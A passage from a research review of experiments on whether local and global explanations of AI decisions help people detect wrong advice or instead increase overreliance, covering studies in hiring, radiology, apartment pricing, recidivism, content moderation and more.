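- local explanations of the model
- statistics about the data used to train it
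- local and global explanations of the model together
- a hybrid of statistics and explanations of the model

None of them is a global explanation of the model by itself. The third matches the description most closely, and if that is what the study used, participants in the "global" group had local explanations too. Statistics about training data are general, but they describe past applicants rather than how the AI decides about new ones.

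The hiring experiment also provided explanations only on request, so some participants may have decided without reading any. Those who asked for help were less confident in their decisions, but they may have asked because they already had doubts.

#### What the original experiments found

The pattern in the combined analysis did not appear in either original study. In the hiring experiment, Cau and Spano found no significant difference in accuracy or overreliance between the four kinds of explanation, or between people with a low and a high need for cognition. In their loan experiment, need for cognition made no significant difference to accuracy among people who saw explanations (p = 0.78). Feature attributions seemed to improve accuracy slightly (p = 0.035), but the result missed the stricter threshold of 0.01 they had set because they were testing several hypotheses.

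The first result, for right advice, may be a real effect that only the combined experiments were large enough to detect. The second is less convincing because it comes from a subset of only 133 decisions and an interaction that barely reached significance. That is too little evidence to justify giving operators different explanations according to their personality.

### A board game, simulated radiology and prescriptions

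Two other research teams compared several kinds of explanation and found that explanations could make overreliance worse. In *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023) designed several forms of explanation from principles of cognitive psychology. They tested these in a simulated radiology task and a new version of Coloured Trails, a board game that researchers use to study decisions.

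The explanations did not reduce the errors people made by relying too much on the system, and sometimes increased them. But people finished faster and often made more accurate decisions, without finding the tasks more demanding. The study covers both global and local explanations, but these conclusions don't distinguish between them. Vered and colleagues stress that the benefits depended heavily on the context, so a result from the game may not carry over to radiology.

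In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 experiments, Romeo and Conti (2025) conclude from the study by Vered and colleagues that explanations reinforced unwarranted trust. This conclusion describes the cases in which the system was wrong, but accuracy rose overall, which suggests that trusting the system was often the better choice.

Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2023), in *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration*, tested medical professionals on a task closer to their normal work, using a mock-up of a clinical tool for checking prescriptions. According to Lu's *Clinical decision support*, participants opened a patient's profile, saw whether the AI recommended accepting the prescription, and then confirmed or rejected the recommendation. The recommendation was sometimes wrong, and it came with either no explanation or a local, global,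 example-based or counterfactual one.

This design suits the question because it compares global explanations, local explanations and no explanation in the same task. Naiseh and colleagues concluded that explanations in general can lead to overreliance. Participants found two of the four kinds easier to understand. But Romeo and Conti report that varying the kind of explanation did not significantly improve people's ability to detect wrong recommendations. Operators' preference for a clear explanation is therefore not a good reason to expect them to accept fewer errors.

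Experience may make a larger difference than the kind of explanation. Romeo and Conti report an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists AI suggestions for scoring mammograms. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The gap between the two groups was 26 points, compared with 2.5 points between the two kinds of explanation in the chest X-ray experiment, though the tasks differ, so the comparison is rough.

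### The comparisons side by side

The table treats the combined analysis and the original hiring experiment separately because they reached different conclusions from overlapping data.

| Task and participants | Local explanation | "Global" explanation | Result when the AI was right | Result when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, 220 physicians | Boxes around the relevant areas | A typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis | Correct diagnoses: 92.8% with local, 85.3% with global | Correct diagnoses: 23.6% with local, 26.1% with global (not significant) |
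| Loans and hiring combined, 242 people recruited online | Feature attributions | Loans: a rule for each applicant. Hiring: probably local and global explanations together | Odds of a correct decision 1.46 times as high with local | Unsure AI only: local reduced overreliance in people with a low need for cognition and increased it in those with a high need |
| Hiring alone, people recruited online | Explanations of single decisions, on request | Training-data statistics, or local and global explanations together | No significant difference in accuracy, right and wrong advice together | No significant difference in overreliance |
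| Board game and simulated radiology | Included among several forms | Included among several forms | Explanations often improved accuracy, right and wrong advice together | Explanations did not reduce automation bias and sometimes increased it |
| Prescriptions, medical professionals | One of four kinds tested | One of four kinds tested | – | Varying the kind of explanation did not significantly improve detection of wrong advice |

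## Why can an explanation of one decision make wrong advice more convincing?

Researchers have suggested three ways a local explanation could increase overreliance. People may take it as a sign that the system is competent. It may draw their attention to the evidence for the advice and away from everything else. Or they may be reassured that an explanation exists without reading it. Experiments that compare local explanations with none give each idea some support, but a few also found explanations that reduced overreliance.

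### Job applicants with scores that were too low

Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, asked 218 people to rate how well six applicants suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants saw each applicant's CV and an algorithm's score from 0% to 100%. Three of the scores were accurate, meaning they matched the judgement of graduate students in organisational psychology, and the other three were 40% too low. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five features, such as final grade and English skills, had raised or lowered each score.

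When the scores were wrong, participants who saw the charts stayed closer to them than participants who saw no charts (p = 0.003), even though the charts should have helped them notice the errors. Whenever a score was too low, the bars in its chart were too low as well, and one chart showed English skills lowering the score of an applicant whose CV described fluent English. When the scores were accurate, the charts made no significant difference.

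Participants partly corrected the wrong scores. Their ratings differed from these scores by 27 points on average, compared with 15 points for the accurate scores, which they would have done better to leave unchanged. The researchers had predicted that charts would help people notice errors. They found the opposite effect in an exploratory analysis, so the finding needs to be replicated. Only about 40% of the participants had experience selecting applicants, but this experience did not change the main results.

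### A sign of competence

Hunsicker and colleagues found that charts made people feel they understood the algorithm better (3.04 versus 2.58 on a five-point scale) but hardly changed their ratings of its competence or their trust in it. This is not what we would expect if people took an explanation as a sign of competence. People with charts also found the wrong scores about as unexpected as people without them did, so the charts seem to have weakened people's response to scores that surprised them rather than hidden the errors.

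The researchers suggest that a feeling of understanding may be enough to make people follow a score more closely. Alternatively, people may credit a system for being open about its reasons, whatever they are. The study measured perceived competence but not perceived openness, so it can't distinguish between the two.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) tested 274 participants, who received AI advice alone or with one of three explanations: the important features, examples, or both. None of the explanations improved reliance compared with advice alone. Those with examples appeared to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret, but people who saw them also relied more on wrong recommendations.

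### Attention drawn to the advice

Eye tracking gives the most direct evidence that explanations steer attention. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), 30 people inspected moulds for faults with the help of an AI that sometimes highlighted the suspected fault and sometimes gave only its verdict.

| AI's performance | What the researchers measured | With highlights | Without highlights |
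|---|---|---|---|
| Found the fault | Share of trials in which people looked at the fault | 93.9% | 73.5% |
| Highlighted the wrong place | Share of trials in which people looked at the fault | 53.6% | 74.9% |
| Highlighted the wrong place | Time spent searching the rest of the mould | 1.6 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Raised a false alarm | Time spent searching the rest of the mould | 2.1 seconds | 3.9 seconds |

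Correctly placed highlights drew people's eyes to the fault about as much as misplaced ones drew them away from it. People can look at a fault without recognising it, but they are unlikely to report one they never look at. The shorter search after false alarms may have done no harm in these trials, but people could not have known that when they stopped looking.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports a similar shift among people who checked AI advice on hospital rosters. With explanations, they gave relatively more attention to the advice and less to the shift plan itself. The researchers think the explanations reduced the need to check the plan by eye, but people may also simply have checked less. The same ambiguity affects the "simple trust" result for physicians who saw boxes on X-rays.

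Attention may affect experts' decisions too. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues in which 92 radiologists read mammograms, some with heatmaps showing the areas on which the AI based its suggestion. Heatmaps improved accuracy only when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, they tended to encourage over-diagnosis, probably because radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected others. But overall, the groups did not differ significantly.

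The idea that explanations steer people's attention accounts for errors with images better than for the results with job applicants. A highlight draws attention to one part of an image, but each of the applicants' charts covered all five features that the job description emphasised.

### Explanations that people barely read

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, they made a first prediction from a table of data, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final prediction. The suggestion came either with no explanation or with the importance of each feature, shown as a bar chart, a text or highlighting in the table.

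Participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation in 45% of cases. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong option, and 87% of those tested missed it. The 87% figure overstates how little people read in general, because the instruction came with the easiest case and the AI's suggestion matched everyone's first choice, so nobody had much reason to read on. Across all cases, participants took about twice as long to make their final choice when the AI disagreed with them.

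Quick decisions were as accurate as slow ones, so brief reading did not mean careless work. Participants were right 65.5% of the time before they saw the AI's suggestion and 72.3% afterwards, about the same as the 73% they would have reached by always following the AI.

The explanation's format seemed to matter more than this lack of attention would suggest. When the AI disagreed with a participant's first choice, the odds of switching to its answer were 6.5 times as high with a text explanation as with none, and 4.9 times as high with a bar chart. Highlighting had no significant effect, although all three formats gave the same type of information.

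The estimates are very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 22 for texts. Some of the difference may also come from the AI's suggestions, because the researchers tested texts and bar charts in a second round with a different AI.

Written explanations did not help everyone tell the AI's right suggestions from its wrong ones. The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer after reading an explanation.

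| Participants | AI right, first choice wrong | AI wrong, first choice right |
|---|---|---|
| No previous experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Previous experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |

People without experience followed wrong suggestions almost as often as right ones. A text seems to have persuaded them whether or not the suggestion was right. However, the groups were small, and Spillner and colleagues did not test whether the differences between them were statistically significant. They also say that experienced people may have been more sceptical rather than better at interpreting explanations.

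### Explanations that make checking cheaper

In Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, the researchers argue that overreliance is a choice, even if people don't make it consciously. Checking an answer takes effort and pays off only if the AI is wrong. In simplified form, it is worthwhile when:

chance that the AI is wrong × value of avoiding the error > cost of checking

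An explanation can reduce overreliance by making the AI's advice easier to check, but it will achieve little if checking the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task without the AI.

The researchers tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and its accuracy was usually 80%. Some participants saw only the suggestion, and others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

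The highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance in small mazes of 10 by 10 squares, but reduced it in mazes of 50 by 50 squares (estimated effect 1.74, 95% credible interval 0.89 to 2.76). This estimate appears to be in log-odds, which would make the odds of accepting a wrong answer almost six times as high without the path. The result for medium-sized mazes also suggested a reduction but was inconclusive.

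Other participants received the path in words ("left, up, right") and had to trace it themselves. They accepted about as many wrong answers as people who received no explanation. This is evidence that the mere presence of an explanation is not enough to increase overreliance. In a small exploratory experiment, the highlighted path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

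People also overrelied less when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze than when they earned 1 cent. If an AI is wrong once in five mazes, a check that always prevents the error is worth an average of 10 cents per maze at the higher rate and a fifth of a cent at the lower one. People valued explanations more when they saved more effort. In the last experiment, they gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for a highlighted path than for a written one.

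These highlighted paths were unusually good explanations because they revealed every error, even to people without expertise. Vasconcelos and colleagues do not know whether the result extends to explanations that show only which parts of an image or text mattered most. The effort of checking may also explain why the charts failed in the study of job applicants. Comparing five bars with a CV takes about as much work as judging the applicant from the CV, although that study did not measure effort.

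### Better use of right advice

An explanation can make people more accurate without making them reject more wrong advice. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 200 missions. An automated adviser recommended the better one 75% of the time. For half the missions, a basic display showed how the adviser weighed travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. For the other half, a detailed display also showed its calculations, so a careful student could see errors such as a wrong number or a failure to include the rain.

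| | Basic display | Detailed display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Correct decisions, calculated from the rows above | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

With the detailed display, the students did better than the adviser did alone and better than the roughly 83% they had managed without advice, although that figure comes from 20 practice missions at the start. This is one of the few results that come close to complementarity. But nearly all of the improvement came from accepting correct advice. Overreliance stayed at about 27%, even though the display contained the evidence of each error, and the students generally became more inclined to agree with the adviser. The experiment compared more explanation with less, so it doesn't show what the basic display achieved.

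About half of the students also saw whether the adviser was "highly" confident (right 90% of the time) or "somewhat" confident (right 60% of the time). This information had no overall benefit. Students rejected more wrong advice when the adviser was somewhat confident than when it was highly confident (74% versus 64%), but they also accepted less right advice (87% versus 91%). People can use a confidence level to decide how suspicious to be of a recommendation, but not to check the recommendation itself.

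### Making people engage

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experiments and concluded that explanations alone are often not enough to reduce automation bias, and that getting people to check the advice is more promising. Cecil and colleagues found that complex explanations increased mental effort and made information harder to process, but Jacobs and colleagues found that very simple ones were especially misleading when the AI was wrong.

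In another reviewed experiment, Kupfer and colleagues asked 93 people to select job candidates with an AI dashboard. People checked recommendations more thoroughly if they knew the AI could make errors, but stressing their responsibility for the decision had no significant effect. The review does not pool the results statistically and leaves out conference papers.

Some designs force people to think before they can agree with an AI. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment with 199 people on three such designs. According to Romeo and Conti, one made people wait, one showed help only on request, and one made people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion. Together, the three designs reduced overreliance compared with simple explanations. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and the benefit was greater for those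 who enjoy effortful thinking.

It is less clear whether these designs do harm when the AI is right. Romeo and Conti report that people then did about equally well with forcing designs and simple explanations, but Vasconcelos and colleagues report that the forcing designs also made people rely less on correct advice.

Other experiments also support having people decide before they see the AI's advice. Romeo and Conti report that Agudo and colleagues found that people judging a defendant's guilt were more likely to agree with a wrong AI assessment if they saw it before forming their own view. However, Cabitza and colleagues found that doctors who decided first sometimes stuck to their own diagnosis or, if the AI agreed with them, trusted it too much later. All the participants in the dropout study decided first, and they still abandoned a right answer for a wrong one in 34% of the cases where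 the AI misled them. The longer they had spent on their first choice, the less likely they were to switch, which could protect them from bad advice but also make them ignore good advice.

There is much less evidence for partial explanations. One version of the maze path stopped at the wall that the AI had wrongly crossed. The 16 people who saw it accepted fewer wrong answers than those who saw no path, but did not clearly differ from those who saw the full path. Cabitza and colleagues instead withheld the AI's verdict and showed 16 orthopaedists similar past cases, some supporting the doctor's first diagnosis and some contradicting it.

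The finding by Jacobs and colleagues suggests that leaving information out helps only in some cases, probably when the gap reveals the error, as in the maze, or gives people a reason to work out the answer themselves.

### What should carry over to global explanations

The experiments in this section tested explanations of single outputs, so they provide mostly indirect evidence about global explanations. Failure to read the explanation seems likely to be a greater problem with global explanations, because operators would typically study one only once, before they know which parts they will need. Participants in the music recommender study overlooked even a complete list of features.

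A feeling of understanding could weaken people's response to errors in the same way. Global explanations can produce this feeling even in people who misread them, as in the heart disease study by Sivaprasad and colleagues. The video explaining how the writing assistant worked also seems to have led people to accept more of its flawed suggestions.

A global explanation should steer operators' attention less, because it doesn't point to one part of the case at hand, but it might still lead them to check only the features it lists. It also doesn't give operators a separate argument for each wrong output, as a local explanation does. The study of a board game and simulated radiology by Vered and colleagues offers a hint that this matters. In Romeo and Conti's summary, people showed stronger automation bias with local explanations if the system had made a good first impression, although local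 explanations also improved their focus.

A global explanation rarely makes a single output easier to check, but it can change an operator's estimate of the chance that the output is wrong. Suppose a loan officer needs three minutes to check an AI's score, and an undetected error leads to twenty minutes of extra work. Checking then saves time on average if the chance of an error is above 15%. If the score is wrong for 10% of applicants overall, an officer who knows only that average has no reason to check anyone. But if it is wrong for 40% of self-employed applicants, and the officer can infer from how the score works that it is often wrong for them, checking their files is worth the time.

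## Does seeing how a model works help people find its mistakes or limit its use?

A loan officer who infers from a model's formula that its scores are unreliable for self-employed applicants could ask for a correction before release, not use the scores for those applicants, or overrule individual scores that are wrong. The evidence on overruling is the most discouraging. In a series of large experiments, people who could see a model's formula were usually worse at correcting its big mistakes than people who could not. When people set limits on a model's use, a list of the words it relied on made them faster but no more accurate. Researchers have found faults before release by reading a model's formula or rules, but the studies below do not show that global explanations are better for this than local ones.

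### Apartment prices with a visible formula

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 online workers estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a linear regression, a weighted sum like the loan score. One version used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Another used eight features but kept the same weights for those two.

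Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment. Some participants also saw the model's weights and its prediction, while others saw only the prediction. On ordinary apartments both versions gave the same rounded prediction, so the groups differed only in how the researchers presented the model. The weights are a complete global explanation, and participants who saw them could also work out how much each feature added to the predicted price. No group received only a local explanation.

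In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and then priced twelve more. For each of the twelve, they guessed what the model would predict (a forward prediction test), saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the sale price. People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions most accurately (p < 0.001). Those who saw all eight weights guessed least accurately, worse even than people who saw no weights.

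Being better able to predict the model's output did not help people use it better. On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the participants, so copying its predictions would have improved their estimates. People who saw the short formula deviated from the model's predictions about as much as people who saw only the outputs of the eight-feature version (p = 0.5). Those who saw the formula reported slightly more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference did not appear again in the second experiment.

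The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, which made the model's predictions far too high. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. People who saw the weights stayed closer to this inflated price than people who did not. The table shows how the result changed across the four experiments.

| Experiment | Participants | Main change | Effect of visible weights on correcting the three-bathroom price |
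|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Worse (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Worse (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every apartment before hearing about the model | No clear difference (p = 0.847) |
| 4, no warning | 397 | No guess about the model's prediction | Worse (p < 0.001) |
| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual layout | No clear difference (p = 0.996) |

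The other odd apartment was a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the results for it were less consistent. In the first two experiments, showing the model's weights did not significantly change how far people's prices were from the model's prediction, but people who saw the weights gave less accurate prices. People who had no model priced this apartment most accurately.

### Why the formula got in the way

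Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula gave people too much to look at, so they failed to notice that the apartment was strange. They also considered whether people's guesses of the model's prediction had influenced their final prices, since these guesses stayed on the screen in the first two experiments. People who knew the formula had guessed high, which may have raised their final price. Those who didn't know it had often assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they had guessed lower.

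The fourth experiment dropped the guess, and people who saw the formula still did worse, so the number on the screen can't be the whole explanation. To test a remedy, the researchers showed half of the participants a message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asking them to take this into account. The message led people to correct the model more (p < 0.001), and the disadvantage of seeing the formula disappeared. For an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the remaining difference was not significant either (p = 0.101).

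This fits the idea that people overlooked the layout, but "overload" seems too strong a word for the effect of a formula with two weights. The formula may instead have drawn attention to bathrooms and floor area and away from the number of bedrooms, just as a misplaced highlight draws attention away from a fault. The researchers did not record where people looked, so they could not tell whether the cause was overload or misdirected attention.

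To give such a warning, someone has to know which cases are unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose training a second model to detect them. This would help with strange inputs but not with mistakes on ordinary ones. They also suggest hiding the formula until people ask for it, and having people make their own estimate first, as in the third experiment.

A pilot study for that experiment gives another reason to ask for the estimate early. People who had seen the short formula with earlier apartments made first estimates for the next apartment that were closer to the model's prediction, which they had not yet seen (p < 0.001). They had probably learned the weights and begun to use them. This is a sign of a good mental model, but an operator who prices apartments the way the model does is no longer an independent check on it.

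These results come from members of the public pricing apartments with one kind of model, and the large mistakes all involved apartments with too many bathrooms. Estate agents might have noticed the extra bathrooms whether or not they saw the formula.

### Unfair decisions

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, compared global with local explanations on a different kind of fault, a prediction that depends on race. They trained a logistic regression on records from Florida to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Then 160 online workers each rated the fairness of six predictions on a scale from 1 to 7. Each worker saw one of four explanations:

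- **Feature weights:** rows of plus and minus signs for each feature (global).
- **Training statistics:** the share of past defendants in each category, such as an age group, who had the predicted outcome. The researchers called this global, although it describes only the data.
- **Counterfactuals:** the changes to this defendant's record that would reverse the prediction (local).
- **Similar cases:** usually the share of past defendants with an identical record who had the predicted outcome (local).

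In two of the six cases, the original model would have made the opposite prediction if the defendant's race had been different. Workers rated these predictions as less fair than the others (p < 0.001), and the gap was larger with local explanations than with global ones. It was significantly larger with counterfactuals than with feature weights (p = 0.02). There was weaker evidence that it was larger with counterfactuals than with training statistics, and larger with similar cases than with feature weights (p = 0.07 for both).

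The small weight on race helps explain this. It was 0.177, which in a logistic regression can change a predicted probability by at most 4.4 percentage points. Race therefore reversed a prediction only when the model was almost undecided, and the model's confidence in these cases never exceeded 54%. The counterfactual showed directly that race had decided a particular case, while someone reading the weights would see that race counted a little for everyone and would have to work out that it had decided this one.

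Even so, the counterfactual led only people who objected to the use of race to rate the original model as less fair than a version trained on data that the researchers had adjusted to reduce the bias. About a third of the workers considered the use of race fair or neutral. Global explanations made predictions seem fairer to people who already trusted machine learning. Compared with showing similar cases, this effect was significant for feature weights (p = 0.01) but not for training statistics (p = 0.10). The study measured opinions about fairness, so it doesn't show whether anyone would have overruled a prediction.

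The design also favoured local explanations, because a third of the cases each worker saw were ones in which race could reverse the model's decision. Only 23 of about 1,000 cases were like this in the data that Dodge and colleagues drew on. An auditor reading local explanations one by one would therefore rarely come across such a case, whereas the global explanation shows the weight on race from the start. The researchers recommend using global explanations to evaluate the model and local ones to examine individual cases. Their results give some support to the advice on local explanations, but they report no matching advantage of global explanations in exposing bias in the model as a whole.

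A later study, *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), compared six ways of displaying explanations of biased models and reports that higher comprehension went with lower trust. All six displays explained single predictions, so the study doesn't compare them with global explanations.

### Finding faults before use

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the model's formula to find the mistake they tested. They saw that the model would put an unreasonable value on extra bathrooms, so they chose apartments that would expose this. Seeing the same two weights seems to have distracted participants from the error. The researchers were looking for a weakness and could consider any apartment, while the participants had one apartment to price. Spotting the error also took knowledge of the subject, as it did with the pneumonia model's asthma rule.

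Image models are harder to inspect in this way because their inputs are pixels rather than named features such as bathrooms or asthma. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations can reveal a false cue that nobody suspects, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. In their example, an engineer receives a model for detecting knee arthritis in X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image.

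The researchers built such faults on purpose. For example, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty, so that a network for estimating bone age would learn to use the tag. Other models learned to rely on stripes or a blurred background. To confirm the fault, the researchers added the cue to images the model had placed in other classes. They counted the model as faulty if it then assigned more than 85% of those images to the class linked to the cue.

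When an X-ray contained the tag, feature attributions highlighted it, but they also raised a false alarm by highlighting it for a sound model that ignored it. When an X-ray had no tag, the attributions could not point to it. For three of the four methods tested, the attributions of faulty and sound models still differed on these images, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 (1 means identical). But an engineer wouldn't normally have a sound version of the model for comparison, and the difference would not reveal that the tag was the cause. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, even to someone testing for it.

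Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some participants knew which false cues the model might have learned, and the others had no warning. The table shows the median answers, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
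|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Feature attributions | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who were warned and saw concept scores clearly rejected the faulty model. The researchers conclude that none of the explanations worked for cues people didn't already suspect. That may be slightly too harsh, because unwarned people who saw attributions or concept scores rated the faulty model a point below the sound one, while those who saw only predictions rated the two equally. The explanations seem to have raised some doubt, but not enough to stop a release.

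Concept scores come closest to a global explanation, because they measure how much a whole class of outputs depends on a concept such as stripes. However, someone has to name the concept first, so the method can only test an existing suspicion. The pneumonia model's curves, by contrast, included asthma because it was one of the model's features, whether or not anyone had thought to ask about it. Global explanations have this advantage for models with named features, but Adebayo and colleagues did not test such a model. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of their conclusion, arguing that some explanations may reveal unsuspected cues.

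### A claim that its source does not support

A well-known survey, *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2020), appears to contain the missing comparison. It reports that researchers found global explanations more effective than local explanations of the same classifier for finding the model's weaknesses. It cites *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), which introduced the if-then rules that Cau and Spano later treated as model-centric.

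Ribeiro and colleagues describe these rules as local explanations. In their user study, participants predicted what a model would do on new cases with the rules, another local format or no explanation. Participants predicted more accurately and with less effort when they had the rules. This is evidence that one local format works better than another for predicting a model's behavior, but it doesn't show that global explanations are better for finding weaknesses.

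The paper does give examples of local rules that exposed models' faults to its authors. Race and gender featured prominently in the rules for a model that predicted whether released prisoners would reoffend, which, according to the paper, would make the model unfair for bail decisions. Another model answered questions about a photograph of a dog. According to its rule, the word "What" was almost enough to produce the answer "dog", and the model gave that answer even when asked about the floor.

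Mohseni and colleagues may have been thinking of another paper from the same year, *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP models* (Ribeiro, 2018). It presents general rules for rewording a text that keep its meaning but change the model's answer. These rules caused four times as many mistakes as the bugs human experts found. They describe how to make a model fail, not how it decides, so they are closer to behaviour descriptions than to global explanations.

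### Setting limits on use

People can decide in advance which cases to leave to a model instead of checking every output. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) tested this with 240 online workers and a model that detects toxic comments. The workers wrote rules, each of which was a keyword. The system would report a comment to moderators only if it contained one of the keywords and the model judged it toxic.

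The model had learned from Wikipedia comments. Half of the workers wrote rules for other Wikipedia comments, and half for comments from Reddit, where the model was much less accurate. Everyone could search for a word and read the comments that contained it. There were four versions of the tool, with about 30 people using each version on each site:

- **Manual:** no model, so a rule would report every comment containing the keyword.
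- **Labels:** the model's verdict on each comment.
- **Labels and highlights:** the verdict, with the words behind each "toxic" verdict highlighted.
- **Labels, highlights and word list:** all of the above, plus the 15 words that the model used most often as reasons.

Lai and colleagues call the last version "global explanations", but it also included local explanations (the highlights). The effect of adding a global explanation is therefore the difference in results between the last two versions.

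People who saw the model's labels for Wikipedia comments wrote rules that were more precise than the model alone, meaning that a larger share of the reported comments were toxic. They also did better than people with the manual version (p < 0.001). Even "you" worked well as a keyword, because the model usually distinguished its use in attacks from other uses. Highlights and the word list did not improve precision further.

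On Reddit, the word list seemed to do harm. Each person's rules taken together were less precise with the list than with labels alone (p = 0.028) or the manual version (p = 0.004), although the average precision of individual rules was similar in all groups (p = 0.864). The two measures can differ because common words count for more in the combined figure. Suppose one rule reports 100 comments, 90 of them toxic, and another reports 900 different ones, 450 of them toxic. The average precision is 70%, but the combined precision is 54%.

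People who had the list wrote more rules per minute than people who saw only labels (p = 0.031). They also chose more of the listed words, which suggests that they copied from the list without carefully checking how the model handled each word. On Reddit, only six of the 15 words were more precise than the model alone.

Lai and colleagues illustrate the copying with a common swear word that had low precision on Reddit, but 58.6% of people in each group chose that word, so it doesn't explain why the list did worse than labels alone. A milder swear word and a mild insult, both on the list, fit the copying explanation better. Both were among the ten most common rules in the list group but not in the labels group, and neither was more precise than the model alone.

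It is also unclear how much of the harm came from the global explanation. The researchers report no significant difference on Reddit between people who had the list and people who had only labels and highlights. The list may have added to a small effect of the highlights, or the groups may have been too small to show the list's separate effect.

The list ranked words by how often the model relied on them, which does not show how often those predictions were right. Lai and colleagues suggest taking the model's confidence into account when choosing the words, or reminding people to look at wrong predictions before they adopt a keyword. The workers could judge a rule only by reading some of the comments it would affect. Real moderators usually also have records of past decisions, which they could use to measure how often the model is right about comments containing a given word.

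## Does it help more to tell people where a system fails?

A behaviour description states how often the system is right about a particular kind of case, information that the word list for toxic comments lacked. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong give the example of a company that might tell users its spam filter wrongly flags 53% of marketing emails.

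People can use the 53% figure without judging whether the filter's logic makes sense, because they only have to recognise a marketing email. But the figure doesn't show why the filter mishandles these emails, so they have no basis for guessing whether it also mishandles appeals from charities.

Experiments show that information about failures can help, though it has corrected fewer errors than its designers hoped. None of the studies below compares a behaviour description with an account of the system's logic in the same task, so they don't show which helps more.

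### Warnings on difficult cases

Cabrera and colleagues gave 225 online workers one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images or identifying birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some also saw a warning whenever a case belonged to one of two groups that the AI handled badly. In a typical warning, workers read that the AI was 20% accurate for that type of case.

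The researchers simulated the AI and told workers that it was 90% accurate. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, but on only 2 of 5 cases in the first weak group and 1 of 5 in the second.

| Task | First weak group | Second weak group | Overall accuracy with AI and warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | Fewer than 50 words | More than three exclamation marks | Higher than working alone (p < 0.001) |
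| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses | No significant difference |
| Birds | Two species of wren | Two species of woodpecker | Higher than working alone (p = 0.048) |

These results show the combined effect of the AI and the warnings. To isolate the effect of the warnings, we have to compare workers who saw them with workers who saw only the AI's answers. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between those groups in any task.

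Warnings clearly helped people correct the AI in only one of the six weak groups, woodpeckers. Workers who saw the AI's answers without warnings identified woodpeckers less accurately than workers who also got warnings or workers who had no AI. The warnings seem to have kept people from abandoning their own sound judgement. They made no significant difference in the other five groups. With satellite images, workers were about 90% accurate on their own and could catch the AI's errors without warnings.

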